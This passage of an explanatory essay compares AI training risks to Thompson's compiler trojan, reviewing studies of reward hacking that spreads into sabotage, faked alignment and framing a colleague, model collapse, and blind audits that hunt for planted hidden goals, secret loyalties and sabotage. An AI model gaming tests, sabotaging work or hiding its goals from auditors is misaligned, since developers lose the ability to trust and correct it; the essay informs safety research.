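Faulty tests could renew a tendency to cheat. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned reward hacking in programming exercises from Anthropic's real training. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the habit spread into wider misbehavior, including sabotage and pretending to share the developers' goals.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or the details of its training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with four openly available models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report that the models often learned to cheat, but that wider misbehavior followed less consistently. One of the worst-affected models framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials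 in one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5 percent of trials in three others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another replication, again with an open set of exercises. Cheating increased misbehavior when averaged over four or five training runs, and training on exercises without the loopholes reduced it.

Loopholes in training exercises are common. The developers of Avalon-M1 made 305 corrections to their training exercises and tests during a single run. Some of the exercises had revealed their answers.

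A faulty test can affect every model that trains on it, even if no model learns from another. In this respect it is more like an error in a compiler's source than a flaw in its binary, and people can remove it by correcting the test. The problem is harder if a model that has learned to cheat writes data, tests or code for the next one. Separate experiments have shown that cheating can spread into other behavior and that a tendency to cheat can pass to a student model. Nobody appears to have traced a flaw through both steps in a real development program.

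### Model collapse

A model can also pass on gaps in its knowledge. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on data that the previous model had generated. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the models gradually lost information about the real data, a process known as model collapse.

Suppose one real document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, the successor never learns about the bird, and no later model can recover it from generated text alone.

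The 2024 result led to predictions that AI would run out of usable data, but the models in that study trained under unusually harsh conditions, with each generation's output replacing the old data. Later experiments kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* lists this as a way to reduce collapse, but says too much generated data still produces a worse model than real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

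Some researchers doubt that keeping the old data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one group that thinks it only delays collapse, and another that found collapse even when real and generated data were mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, and that even a small share of generated data can cause it. It also cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps the process stable.

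The theory allows for generated data to be useful, and Patel's study found that it was. Researchers also filter the data they generate, whereas the models in the 2024 experiment learned from unfiltered output. Careless training on generated data can cause collapse, but so far collapse hasn't stopped AI from improving.

### Has anyone compared AI with Thompson's compiler?

A few authors have made the comparison directly, though most offer little evidence. A forum post called *Is a self iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson style trojans* poses the question without testing it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* argues that some risk will remain as long as people can't fully work out what a neural network does. Bell Labs programmers could in principle have read Thompson's binary one instruction at a time, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way.

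Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* reports a demonstration in which a compiler altered an AI model while translating it for a computer to run. The researchers concluded that developers need to know where every part of the chain came from. But the flaw was in an ordinary compiler and did not pass from one model to another, so DDC could in principle still expose it.

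The closest study is *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which examined whether bad benchmarks could lead three coding agents that rewrite their own tools, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, to build a flaw into those tools. The researchers had difficulty getting the full effect of one kind of flaw on all three systems, and on two of them it had not appeared after four generations. The study identifies the benchmark as a plausible weak point because it determines which changes survive. However, these agents' tools are ordinary code, which people can read and correct far more easily than model weights.

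### Is there a DDC for models?

DDC compares two binaries bit for bit, but training seldom produces the same weights twice. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Training spreads an enormous number of sums over many chips, and if the order of addition varies, tiny differences appear and grow. With enough care, developers could make training repeatable, but an exact rerun would also repeat any flaw in the training data, just as a reproducible build repeats a flaw in the compiler.

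More fundamentally, a model has nothing equivalent to source code. DDC relies on the source to determine what the compiler should do with every input, but training code and data don't determine a model's behavior in this way. Two training runs with different starting weights can follow the same instructions perfectly and still produce models that answer differently. Anthropic's written constitution describes how Claude should behave, but no such document can settle the right answer to every question. A mismatch between two models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either has a flaw.

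Testers would also struggle to find an independent second model. AI developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so the models may share mistakes, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

Researchers can still compare behavior, look for suspicious patterns inside the network, or search for a flaw without knowing what it is. They test this last approach with auditing games, in which one team trains an unwanted trait into a model and another tries to find it.

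### How well do blind audits work?

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave the model to four teams of auditors. Three teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can do such an audit only once, because they then know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI auditor that could repeat it many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the AI auditor succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and combining the findings of many such AI auditors raised the rate to 42 percent.

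Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 unwanted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and most had learned not to admit it. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts by only chatting with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write a wide range of prompts.

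Tools for looking inside the network gave mixed results. Anthropic found that these tools, and one for searching the training data, were important for solving the original game. In the larger test, the tools for looking inside the network helped with some models, but none did as well as the best prompting tools, and one, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

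Treutlein and colleagues tested the kind of audit Anthropic does before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, a result random guessing would produce once in 32 attempts. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three models trained for sabotage. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but summaries and averages of about 2,100 conversations obscured that evidence.

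| Audit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams look for one hidden goal | 3 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic | AI auditor plays the same game | 13% of attempts, 42% when pooled |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI auditor examines 56 models | 35.5% of attempts, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human and AI auditor look for saboteurs among five models | All five classified correctly |
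| Treutlein and colleagues | AI auditor works alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |

The tasks differ too much for the rates to show whether audits are getting better. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs, for example, had no training in hiding what they did. In all these games, researchers had planted the flaw and knew the correct answer. Anthropic cautions that such artificial flaws may not resemble those that arise by accident. When an audit of a real model finds nothing, nobody knows how likely it was to have missed a flaw. A match in DDC is much stronger evidence because, if Wheeler's assumptions hold, it rules out a difference anywhere in the binary.

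The nearest equivalent to DDC's second compiler may be a second model trained on the suspect model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) took 14 of the AuditBench models, trained a student on each one's answers to everyday requests, and then asked the students about their own behavior. With the most direct instructions, 22 percent of the original models' answers disclosed the hidden behavior, compared with 65 percent of the students' answers, with each student measured at the stage of training when its rate was highest. Students of an ordinary model rarely made false disclosures. The rate was at most 1.5 percent for 12 of the 14 behaviors, but it reached 16.5 percent for the other two.

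This check depends on the same inheritance that makes subliminal learning worrying, so it works best when the two models are related. When Prasanna and colleagues used a smaller student with a different base model, most of the improvement disappeared. Unlike DDC's second compiler, an unrelated student would probably learn too little about the suspect to reveal anything.
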